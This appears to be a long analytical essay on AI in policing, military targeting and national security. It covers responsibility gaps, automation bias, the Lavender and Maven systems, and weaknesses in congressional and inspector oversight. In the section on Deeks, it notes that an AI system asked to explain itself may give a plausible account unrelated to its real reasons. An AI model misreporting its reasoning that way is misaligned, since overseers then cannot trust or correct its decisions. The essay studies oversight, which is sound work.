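All these writers attach some value to the judgement of officials, and that judgement is often unfair. In a 2020 study of almost 100 million traffic stops in the United States, Emma Pierson and colleagues found that black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when officers can't easily see who is driving. Speed cameras measure speed regardless of who is driving, and they can't take bribes, as police in many countries do.

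Software might also make better bail decisions than judges. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, uses New York City records to compare judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. It estimates that following the algorithm could have cut the number of defendants jailed before trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime, and could also have reduced racial disparities. This was a simulation, and real judges might not follow the algorithm. But the possible gain is large enough that anyone who wants to preserve human discretion over detention has to explain why that discretion justifies jailing thousands more people.

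Susskind accepts some of this objection. He doubts that bureaucracy was ever very humane, and would rather receive a payment on time from a faceless system than late from a friendly but incompetent official. His example is about benefits, where citizens want the state to act. When it comes to force, they often need the state to hold back, and an official who does nothing may protect them.

Officials use discretion to handle routine cases, such as choosing which of a hundred speeding drivers to stop, and to refuse orders, such as an order to fire into a crowd. A machine is likely to be fairer in routine cases, but equal treatment is no reason to take away an officer's ability to refuse. A democracy could therefore automate traffic enforcement and keep people in charge of detention and crowd control. But people need practice to judge well. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the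 Police*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, warns that officers will lose skills and knowledge as machines take over parts of their work. An officer who has followed the software's advice for ten years may not notice when it is badly wrong.

### Votes, courts and evidence

Another objection is that elections and courts don't depend on the state needing anyone's labour. Retired people do little paid work and don't fight in wars, yet democracies spend large sums on their pensions because they vote. Voters can also reject automated enforcement. In 2010 a majority in Houston voted to remove the city's red-light cameras, and the city switched them off for good in 2011, after a legal fight with the company that ran them.

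The reply is that a vote counts only if somebody carries out the result. Courts have no troops. They rely on officials to obey their rulings and on the government's fear of the consequences of disobeying. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state which no longer needs its people would lose less by taking away their rights. Machines could be built to obey the courts, but a government that wanted to ignore the courts would have a strong reason to change that. Pensioners are also a special case, since nearly all workers expect to become pensioners and many support parents who already are.

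In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument about incentives, comparing AI with oil wealth, but drew the more practical conclusion that societies should strengthen their democratic institutions and spread control of AI widely while people still have economic power. Norway's experience with oil gives this some support.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expected a slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that organisations would take decades to adopt AI fully, and that more and more human work would consist of controlling it. If they are right, states will still need people for a long time, though perhaps for different jobs. The authorities in Xinjiang and American immigration enforcement both hired heavily while they automated, which fits this view. But armies that fear their rivals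 may adopt AI faster than most organisations.

The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that states may soon be able to produce weapons without popular support. Rulers could then easily ignore mass protest, though single hackers or saboteurs could still disrupt large systems. Rulers might have to take saboteurs seriously, but sabotage would be a poor substitute for mass protest, because a saboteur needs nobody's agreement, whereas a general strike works only if a great many people agree with it. Sabotage could also hurt a popular elected government as badly as a dictatorship.

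Several of these claims are hard to test. Danaher's first premise is moral, so data can't settle it. Rouvroy and Berns describe a kind of power that people don't notice, so it is difficult to say what evidence would count against them. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the importance of implicit influence is hard to recognise because "we have never seen its absence". They suggest measuring how complex laws have become, how much of the security apparatus uses AI, and how well democratic procedures still affect what governments do. The last would be the most informative but is the hardest to measure. Legal complexity is a weak sign, since tax codes were growing longer well before AI.

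The part of their argument about force is testable. It predicts that governments that can control people more cheaply will do less to please them. Xu's finding about welfare spending under the Golden Shield is some evidence for this, but comes from a country that was already authoritarian. A better test would follow democracies that automate their police at different times and compare their later spending on the people the police watch most.

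## Who answers for a decision a machine has shaped

When soldiers kill the wrong people, a court or a parliament can ask who gave the order and who carried it out. Those questions are harder to answer if software chose the target, or proposed it to an officer who had a few seconds to look. There may be nobody who can fairly be blamed, a problem known as the responsibility gap, or the blame may fall on someone who could hardly have prevented the mistake.

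### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The best-known account of the gap comes from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not mistaken them for anyone else. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

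1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly answer for the people it kills. It owes its enemies that much respect, and it owes their relatives an explanation.
2. The programmers are to blame only if they were careless. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, and a weapon that learns will do things they could not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
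3. The commander accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, as an artillery officer does. But the more the weapon really chooses its own targets, the less his orders determine what it does, and at some point it is unfair to punish him.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that doesn't suffer.
5. Nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

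Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too young to blame for what they do but act independently enough that their officers don't fully control them.

The argument applies only to a weapon that makes its own choices without being a person. Sparrow accepted that the weapons of 2007 did not qualify, and most of today's probably don't either. Horowitz points out that Israel's Harpy missile will destroy a radar whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school. But an officer who launches one over a city has chosen to run that risk.

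The third step is the easiest to dispute. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a market can't control what it does, and people would blame him for that reason. Sparrow could fairly reply that everyone knows tigers are dangerous, while a commander whose weapon has behaved well in ten thousand tests has no reason to expect a massacre. But that reply makes the deaths look more like an accident than like a crime for which no one can be blamed.

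Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve every shot would avoid the problem only until speed and jamming led armies to drop the requirement. He also saw that approval might not be enough. If a fighter pilot fires because a computer wrongly marked another aircraft as hostile, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame. This problem arises with every decision-support system, even without futuristic AI.

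### Commanders, careless officials and the state

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable if he knew or should have known that his forces were committing crimes and did not prevent or punish them. This does little to fill Sparrow's gap because, as Heller (2023) explains in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a commander is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime. If nobody who programmed or launched the weapon had a guilty mind, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The doctrine is more useful when somebody misused the weapon but nobody knows who. In the case of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors need not name the soldiers responsible if they can show that the soldiers belonged to a group under the commander's control.

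A law against negligence would extend to the people who tested, bought and deployed the weapon. A general who sends it out again after it has attacked an ambulance has been careless, even if the weapon selected the target itself. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though recklessness is sometimes enough. Heller notes that a soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank commits no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, because it concluded that they had not meant to hit a hospital.

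A parliament could make it a crime to deploy a weapon negligently. That would cover many of the cases that worry Sparrow, but not those in which people died even though everyone took reasonable care.

A state's own responsibility doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. Under international law a state answers for what its armed forces do and owes compensation if they break the law, so there is always a state to hold responsible. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew rejected the identification. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families in Iran $61.8 million of taxpayers' money, without admitting legal liability. No official was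 penalized, and by then the ship's captain had received a medal for his service in command.

A parliament can question a minister about a strike that broke no law, so it doesn't need the kind of culprit Sparrow is looking for. A defence minister could even promise in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That might not satisfy the family of someone the weapon killed, but it would give parliament someone to question. The responsibility gap is therefore mainly a problem for criminal courts. It becomes a problem for parliament if members accept "the machine did it" as an answer from a minister.

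### Ordinary gaps and better records

Human soldiers also kill people by mistake without anyone being criminally responsible, so Heller thinks this lack of responsibility counts against autonomous weapons only if they would make such deaths more common. In August 2021, for example, an American drone crew in Kabul mistook an aid worker for a terrorist and killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished no one. Horowitz notes that nobody was personally accountable either when a Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003.

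Critics also worry about "many hands", meaning that if programmers, testers, buyers, commanders and operators all contributed to a death, each can blame the others. Heller answers that more people also means more chances that one of them knew about the danger. He imagines a weapon that kills a group of policemen because it can't tell their uniforms from soldiers'. The officer who launched it didn't know about the flaw, but the programmer who tested it did, and Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. That is doubtful, because a court can normally convict an accomplice only if somebody else committed the crime, and the officer did not. Parliament would probably be a better place to pursue the case, because members could ask why nobody told the army about the test results.

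The philosopher Vincent Müller goes further than Heller. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016), he argues that people should accept some responsibility gaps. He gives the example of a bridge over a river that is usually two metres deep and has not risen above five in 200 years. If an eight-metre flood brings the bridge down, nobody is to blame, because it would waste money to build every bridge for such a flood. Societies don't ban bridges because of such accidents, but they set standards of care and punish people who fall below them. Müller would do the same for weapons, and would treat deaths that occurred despite everyone taking due care as accidents. Manufacturers who ignored the standards would be guilty of a war crime, and soldiers would be responsible if they used a weapon in conditions it wasn't licensed for.

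The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who cross a bridge benefit from it and usually have some say in the government that sets the safety standard, while people who live under another country's drones have no such benefit or say. Müller's plan also depends on inspectors who can say no, and the Pentagon's leaders have been making it harder for testers and safety reviewers to do so.

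Müller is more persuasive about records. An automated weapon can store its orders, all its sensor data and every action it takes, so an investigator need not rely on what frightened soldiers remember. He also expects recording to prevent crimes, and points to police officers who film their own work. The evidence on police has since become less encouraging. *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) found that cameras made no detectable difference to the use of force by more than 2,000 officers in Washington, DC.

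Records help investigators when someone presses them to investigate. On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza. Within four days the army had reconstructed the strikes, shown journalists drone footage, dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. Six of the dead were foreigners whose governments were demanding an explanation. The army keeps the footage, and most people killed in air strikes have no government demanding an explanation for their deaths.

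A log doesn't record anyone's reasons. If it shows that a program gave a man a score of 87 and that an officer approved the strike four seconds later, investigators still won't know what the officer believed a score of 87 meant, or whether his superior had told him to hurry.

### Blame for the nearest operator

Madeleine Clare Elish, who researches how people work with automated systems, named the opposite problem a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system.

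A column in The Observer puts the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of an Air France airliner in this position. In 1979 a valve at the nuclear plant stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut, and they made the accident worse. On the Air France flight in 2009, the autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors. The confused pilots stalled the aircraft, and 228 people died. In both accidents, machines had handled the easy work, and people had to do the hard part in an emergency.

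The operators and pilots did make serious errors, and how much of the blame they deserved is a matter of judgement. The same is true of a lieutenant who approves targets that a program proposes. He has the formal power to refuse, but may lack the time, the information or any encouragement to use it. An inquiry limited to establishing who approved the target will identify the lieutenant and may investigate no further.

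Horowitz discusses making commanders answer for whatever their robots do, as they generally answer for war crimes committed by their units. This would fill the responsibility gap and make commanders more careful, but it could also turn them into a crumple zone, punished for a malfunction that was not their fault. A fairer rule would hold responsible the people who could have changed the outcome. For a decision-support system, those are often the officials who decided how many targets a reviewer must clear in a day and how many errors to tolerate.

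### How well people check machines

Human reviewers protect the public only if they notice the machine's mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people do, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and the instructions described this source as either thoroughly tested or still in training. A random draw determined whether the advice was correct.

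People changed their answer 23% of the time, and their willingness to follow the algorithm varied with how much they knew about AI. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn connect this with other research showing that people who have learned a little about a subject tend to be overconfident. If they are right, a half-day introduction to AI could make an officer a worse reviewer than no course would.

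But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft right, close to the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so some of the apparent automation bias here may have been good sense.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers 14% of the time, against 23% for the civilians. The cadets switched almost twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but this description made almost no difference to the civilians. The cadets were also more sceptical about AI, and slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. In easier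 rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the civilians followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9% of trials, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to this error.

The result gives armies some reason for hope, though it doesn't prove that military training works. The cadets were already better at recognising the aircraft (77% right in practice, against 52% for the civilians), so they needed less advice. The surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became common in that time. Most importantly, the cadets were tested for about 12 minutes, not after eight hours of approving targets while a superior asked for more.

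Long experience with a reliable machine may be the main danger, because someone who has seen a program get 500 cases right has little reason to check the next one carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people missed more errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. They also cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti conclude that the best remedy is to design systems that make people check the answer independently.

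Many laws nevertheless rely on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require it and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect. He argued that the policies can even do harm, because they reassure the public and allow agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the results. Suppose a program makes 100 wrong decisions a month and a reviewer catches 20% of them. If the agency then feels safe enough to use the program on three times as many cases, 240 wrong decisions will get through instead of 80.

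Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the task and that reviewers can catch its errors. They would then need public approval. His evidence comes mostly from civilian government, but a defence ministry could test its own officers in the same way by hiding known errors among real proposals and counting how many they find.

The European Union's AI Act relies more on the reviewers. It will require that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay alert to automation bias, and that two people separately confirm some face-recognition matches, with exceptions for the police. A second reviewer helps much less if both trust the software. The act also exempts military systems, where a reviewer's mistake is most likely to kill someone.

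### Lavender

A major public dispute about human review in war concerns an Israeli system called Lavender. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender scored Palestinians by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad.

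One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the officers, the main check was often whether the target was a man, since the armed wings had no women. This check would catch a woman the program had marked by mistake, but not a man who had the same name as a fighter or was using a fighter's old phone.

The officers also said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, after which the army allowed its widespread use. A 10% error rate across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked, but that figure is uncertain because the army has not published the sample, the result depends on who counts as a member of Hamas, and the number of people marked changed with the score the army required. The army also did not attack everyone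 on the list.

The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful.

This denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, which the Guardian later reported. A colonel who led data science in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, said his team had used machine learning in the 2021 fighting to find unknown members of Hamas from what they knew about other members. He also said that people made the decisions, which fits the army's account.

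Observers outside Israel disagree too. In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues cite a Washington Post investigation and call the early reports that officers had only seconds to review each name "likely incorrect", but the footnote gives no other figure. It says that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. Both accounts could be true, because commanders could have accepted a low level of confidence and officers could then have approved each name quickly.

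At 20 seconds a name, one reviewer working eight-hour days could get through 37,000 names in 26 days. At ten minutes a name, it would take 30 reviewers to finish in the same time. Israel had called up more than 300,000 reservists. Even if few of them could read Arabic intelligence files, 29 extra analysts for a month would not have been a heavy burden.

A proper investigation of each name would take longer than ten minutes. If it took a full working day, the army would have needed more than 1,400 analysts for the same 26 days, and a shortage of staff would have been a real obstacle. But if officers did spend 20 seconds on each name, the most likely explanation is that commanders wanted targets quickly or thought closer checking would achieve little.

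Nobody outside the army can say how typical the 20 seconds were, how accurate Lavender was in use, or how many people died because of its mistakes. The army could probably establish how long reviews took, since computer systems usually record when someone opens and approves a file. Longer reviews would not have prevented all the harm. The officers also said that the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant, which the army disputed. Commanders set such limits, and checking names more carefully would not change them.

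### Maven and the school in Minab

The American counterpart to such systems is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help officers find and select targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using Maven in an army corps performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people did in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With so small a staff, an inquiry into a bad strike would find 99% fewer people who had worked on the targets.

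The US military reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, but this doesn't establish that AI had any part in the strike on the school in Minab. Reports differ on the death toll. The Pentagon promised information when it announced an investigation, but that promise is not an account by anyone responsible.

An inquiry would have to find out how the site became a target, when somebody last checked the record and who approved the attack. If the record was out of date, the software may only have passed the mistake along faster. An officer who reviewed the target using the same record would have approved it too.

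### Why a government might keep a nominal reviewer

*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) argues that AI allows states to deny intent and present mass killing as a software error. The article is polemical, and its argument doesn't fit well with the Israeli army's answer about Lavender. The army insisted that analysts, not an algorithm, made the decisions, just as the Pentagon insists that it keeps a human in the loop.

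Both had good reason to blame a person. A minister who blames a machine will have to say who bought it, who tested it and why it is still in use, and those questions soon lead back to the minister. If an officer formally approved the strike, the government can discipline the officer and keep using the machine. A moral crumple zone therefore suits a government better than an open responsibility gap.

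Making an officer the scapegoat can still cause trouble for the government, because at trial the officer's lawyer will ask how many cases the officer had to clear in an hour and who set that number. The government may prefer to name nobody. By Heller's account of the law, a reviewer who mistakenly approved a target in good faith has not committed a war crime. The government can then say that a human made the decision, and a prosecutor will find that the human is not guilty. This can happen without anyone planning it, because officials may sincerely believe that the review works.

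Even nominal reviewers are worth keeping, because they are witnesses to how an army makes its decisions. The public learned about the 20-second reviews because some of the people doing them talked, and a fully automatic system would have had fewer people who could.

A legislature could check whether review was real by asking for the typical time spent on each case, the share of proposals that reviewers rejected, and the program's error rate in independent tests. Suppose tests found that 10% of the program's proposals were wrong, while reviewers rejected 0.1% of them all. The reviewers would be catching at most one in every 100 wrong proposals.

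## Secrecy and the bodies that oversee the executive

Much of what a security apparatus does is secret, and a legislature can't ask how often officers reject a program's proposals if it doesn't know the program exists. Ashley Deeks, a former government lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI will make this old problem considerably worse for those who are supposed to check the American executive.

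### A black box inside another

Deeks's outer box is official secrecy. A government that hides its intelligence and weapons from enemies also hides them from its own citizens. Even officials with security clearances can't see much of what is hidden, because each is cleared only for the secrets their job requires.

The inner box is the AI, since even its engineers usually can't tell why it chose one target over another. Deeks said in a podcast, *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), that the system, if asked why, may give a plausible explanation unrelated to the real reason. When her interviewer, Alan Rozenshtein, replied that people do this too, she answered that a committee can keep questioning a cabinet secretary until the story makes sense, which is harder with a machine.

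Deeks wants the government to act lawfully and competently, justify its decisions, and answer for them. She chose these standards because people who disagree about whether to build a weapon may still agree on how the government should decide. She is most concerned with AI that can kill people or get them detained, and with cyber weapons that could start a war by accident.

### What each overseer loses

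Deeks, writing in Just Security, lists the traditional checks as Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. She puts Congress first because it can cut off money, pass laws, hold hearings and block nominees. Congress used several of these powers in the 1970s, when a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies.

AI makes it harder for Congress to know what to investigate. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a book review (Patel, 2025), explains that members may not learn how much autonomy a weapon had when it killed bystanders, or whether officials used AI to write an important intelligence report. Members may not try very hard to find out, because both parties think the United States needs AI to compete with China.

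Deeks expects little from the courts. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a partial exception, because its judges are cleared to see secrets and could ask how AI contributed to a request for surveillance. But that court has struggled even with ordinary software. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) automatically compared Americans' phone records with a list of phone numbers every day. The court had allowed the NSA to search only for numbers it had reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met that standard. The agency explained that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. The judges had repeatedly approved the programme without knowing how it worked, and found out only after Justice Department lawyers noticed the problem.

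Those lawyers were useful, but they arrived almost three years late. Deeks thinks lawyers should be involved before an agency builds a system, and doubts that they usually are, partly because agencies buy so many systems from companies. She describes an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software that would issue speeding tickets from real driving data. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. The three groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers. Programmers had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding deserved a ticket and whether two offences close together counted as one. A targeting program involves much harder legal choices, and programmers will already have made them if a lawyer first sees the program after the agency buys it.

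Inspectors general investigate their own agencies and report to both the agency head and Congress. To examine AI, they need technical staff and protection from dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the one at the Defense Department, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

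Deeks also considers checks from outside the government. Allies that share secrets with the United States might refuse to work with a system they considered illegal. This could restrain an American general, though allied officials would answer to their own voters, not American ones. The companies that build the AI understand how it works better than anyone, and their employees could report abuses. Patel thinks companies that sell AI to the military are unlikely to act as a check on the military, although Anthropic has since gone to court against the Pentagon. Deeks has become more pessimistic about companies since she began the book, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*.

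### Presidential signatures and notices to Congress

The law on covert action requires the president to approve each operation in writing and tell the intelligence committees. Deeks proposes a similar statute for the riskiest uses of AI. The president would personally approve each use after hearing from several agencies and their lawyers, and would then notify Congress. The statute would also ban AI from the command and control of nuclear weapons and create a joint congressional committee on AI. She also wants the executive to explain publicly why it uses AI and how it keeps that use lawful, and she suggests an expert board with access to secrets.

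Congress can't work out for itself how an AI system reaches its decisions, but Deeks thinks it could push others to do so. If members regularly asked why a system had chosen one target over another, officials would have a reason to buy systems that produce some explanation. If a system led to the bombing of a village, Congress could refuse to fund it until it was more accurate.

Patel's most serious criticism concerns the notices. A president can report a covert operation as a distinct event, but software that helps to run a battle may operate continuously. If it ranks 5,000 possible targets a day, a notice for each would be useless, and a single notice that the program exists would reveal very little. Congress would have to decide which events count. It could ask for a notice when a system enters service, when officials give it a new role and when it contributes to civilian deaths. Members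 would still need staff who could understand the notices, which Patel doubts they have. She also thinks public explanations could easily become boilerplate.

Deeks builds mostly on existing institutions, and her critics disagree about whether these are strong enough. Patel writes that agencies' internal privacy and civil liberties offices have never had enough access or money. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Deeks's possible model for an expert board, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump removed its three Democratic members. At a panel on the book, the law professor Martin Lederman went further, saying that intelligence officials now have to give the president what he wants or lose their jobs, which prevents government lawyers from acting as a check. If he is right, explainable AI would help lawyers understand an illegal operation but would not make them more willing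 to object to it.

But some existing checks work when a law forces disclosure. Since 2015 the government has had to review important opinions of the surveillance court for release. Patel says the published opinions have shown how some programmes operate and whether agencies obeyed the rules, and she argues from this that the government could reveal more about AI than it claims it can. She suggests extending the practice to opinions on AI, and having the court examine AI when it reviews the rules for warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad. That surveillance had almost 300,000 targets in 2024. The results of the 2015 requirement are a good reason to prefer Deeks's statute to her appeal for voluntary openness.

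### Fewer participants, fewer witnesses

Everyone who takes part in a secret operation can leak, testify or object to a superior. Objecting attracts the least attention of the three but can have the fastest effect. In March 2004 James Comey, then the acting attorney general, and Robert Mueller, the head of the FBI, prepared to resign over a secret NSA surveillance programme, and President George W. Bush agreed to change it. The public did not learn of the programme until December 2005.

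Automation reduces the number of people who could reveal an abuse. Suppose each participant in a serious abuse has a 1 in 500 chance of revealing it, whatever the others do. If 2,000 people take part, there is a 98% chance that at least one will reveal it. If 20 take part, the chance falls to 4%. The Maven system reportedly shrank an American targeting staff by about the same ratio, a hundredfold.

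That assumes each of the 20 is no more likely to talk than each of the 2,000 was. Specialists may know more and have better evidence. If each has a 1 in 50 chance of talking, the chance that at least one does rises to 33%. Past disclosures give some idea of who talks.

| Disclosure | Who made it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, 1971 | Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on them | Copied documents |
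| FBI campaigns against activists, 1971 | Burglars who broke into an FBI office | Stolen files |
| Abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, 2004 | Joseph Darby, a military policeman | Photographs from a fellow soldier |
| NSA equipment in a telephone building, 2006 | Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician | Company documents and what he had seen |
| NSA mass surveillance, 2013 | Edward Snowden, a contractor who had been a system administrator | Copied files |
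| American drone killings, 2015 | Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst | Copied documents |

One person with documents was usually enough to expose a secret, and several of these people were technicians or analysts, whom an automated force would still employ. Only Darby served alongside the people who committed the abuse. These cases therefore weaken the argument that fewer participants mean fewer disclosures. They are a biased sample, though, because they exclude secrets that were never disclosed, and famous leaks are likely to be those with the most documents. Less prominent accounts from ordinary participants also matter, such as those of the officers who described approving Lavender's targets.

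Documents can be hard to understand without a witness. One of the stolen FBI files bore the word "COINTELPRO", the name of a secret programme to disrupt political groups. Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, had to sue the government to find out what the word meant, and he got his first answers more than two years after the burglary.

Governments can also respond to a leak by automating the leaker's job. Two months after Snowden's first disclosures, the head of the NSA, Keith Alexander, said that the agency would cut its system administrators by about 90% and have machines do much of their work, so that fewer people had access to its secrets. This is unusually direct evidence that officials see automation as a way to have fewer potential witnesses. Alexander's aim of protecting intelligence from theft was legitimate, but the same measure would also help keep abuses hidden.

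AI could discourage officials from reporting what they witness, even if it replaces none of them. At the panel on Deeks's book, Rozenshtein warned that a president could use AI to monitor workers throughout the executive branch for compliance with his priorities. Officials who expect software to flag an unusual search or a call to a reporter have another reason to keep quiet.

### Records and who controls them

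Defenders of automation can reply that software keeps records, and that a committee could demand them without waiting for an insider to come forward. The Senate Intelligence Committee did something similar in its study of the CIA's secret prisons, and published a summary in December 2014. A parallel criminal investigation made it hard to interview CIA officers, so the committee's staff worked mainly from more than six million pages of agency records. They concluded that the interrogations were far more brutal than the CIA had told Congress and were not an effective way to get intelligence.

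The study is strong evidence that investigators can learn a great deal from records. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans objected that nobody had interviewed the officers involved, who might have explained what the documents left out. But many of the records were a form of testimony. In 2002, staff at one prison sent messages describing how a prisoner's treatment had upset them, some to the point of tears. A machine's log would have included the times and methods of the interrogation, but not anyone's distress.

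The same case shows how much power an agency has over its own files. In 2005 a senior CIA officer, Jose Rodriguez, had 92 videotapes of interrogations destroyed, and prosecutors never charged him for it. The committee's staff had to read the documents in a CIA-controlled building. In 2010 the agency removed about 900 documents it had already given them. CIA employees later searched the staff's computer files, and the agency's director apologised. The White House also withheld some 9,000 documents.

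The Pentagon would similarly control the records of its AI. Since September 2026 it has required its software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to write or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. People must also approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect security or safety. The department holds these records and decides how secret they are. They could help an investigator find out how a fault got into a weapon's software, but they don't show why the weapon chose a target.

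A committee can issue a subpoena, but the president may claim executive privilege, and the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute an official who refuses to comply. The minority party normally can't issue a subpoena alone. Congress could partly solve this problem by requiring the Pentagon to deposit a copy of each log with an outside body as soon as a system creates it. The Pentagon could still dispute who may read the log, but it could no longer secretly delete the only copy.

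The Pentagon also now uses AI to draft some of the reports Congress requires, according to Fortune (2026). The number of required reports rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, so the time saved is considerable. Many of the reports probably have few readers. But an official who writes a report without AI has to look through the files, may notice something wrong, and can explain the report to a committee afterwards.

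### Ten projects out of more than 300

On 14 October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, published a rare look at how the Pentagon develops military AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a report from NPR, describes the GAO's survey of ten officials about ten of the more than 300 projects the Pentagon is building with AI. The ten projects included tools that identify targets and process surveillance. The GAO asked about the Pentagon's six "tenets" of responsible AI, issued in 2021, which call for oversight and monitoring among other things.

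Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

These answers show that such gaps exist in at least a few projects, but not how common they are. The GAO selected the ten projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Even if it had drawn them at random from 300, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with anywhere from about 20 to 195 such projects, at the 95% confidence level. The officials were also describing their own work, and some of the projects were at an early stage, when a team may reasonably not have planned any monitoring. The six who had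 identified risks may have been the most careful, since looking for risks is part of the job, so the four who did not report any may deserve more attention.

The GAO's findings about staff are firmer because they don't depend on a sample. In February 2026 the division responsible for the tenets had staff in only three of its ten posts, and officials thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its own plan for responsible AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Three people can't closely check more than 300 projects. Other parts of the department may do some of that checking, but Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, complained in 2025 that the Pentagon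 was often unclear about who was responsible for what.

The Pentagon agreed to deal with the staffing problem and to give the council a charter, but by 22 October it had done neither. The GAO, which can only make recommendations, asked Congress to order the Pentagon to carry out some of its earlier ones, including one to define which organisations are responsible for what in AI.

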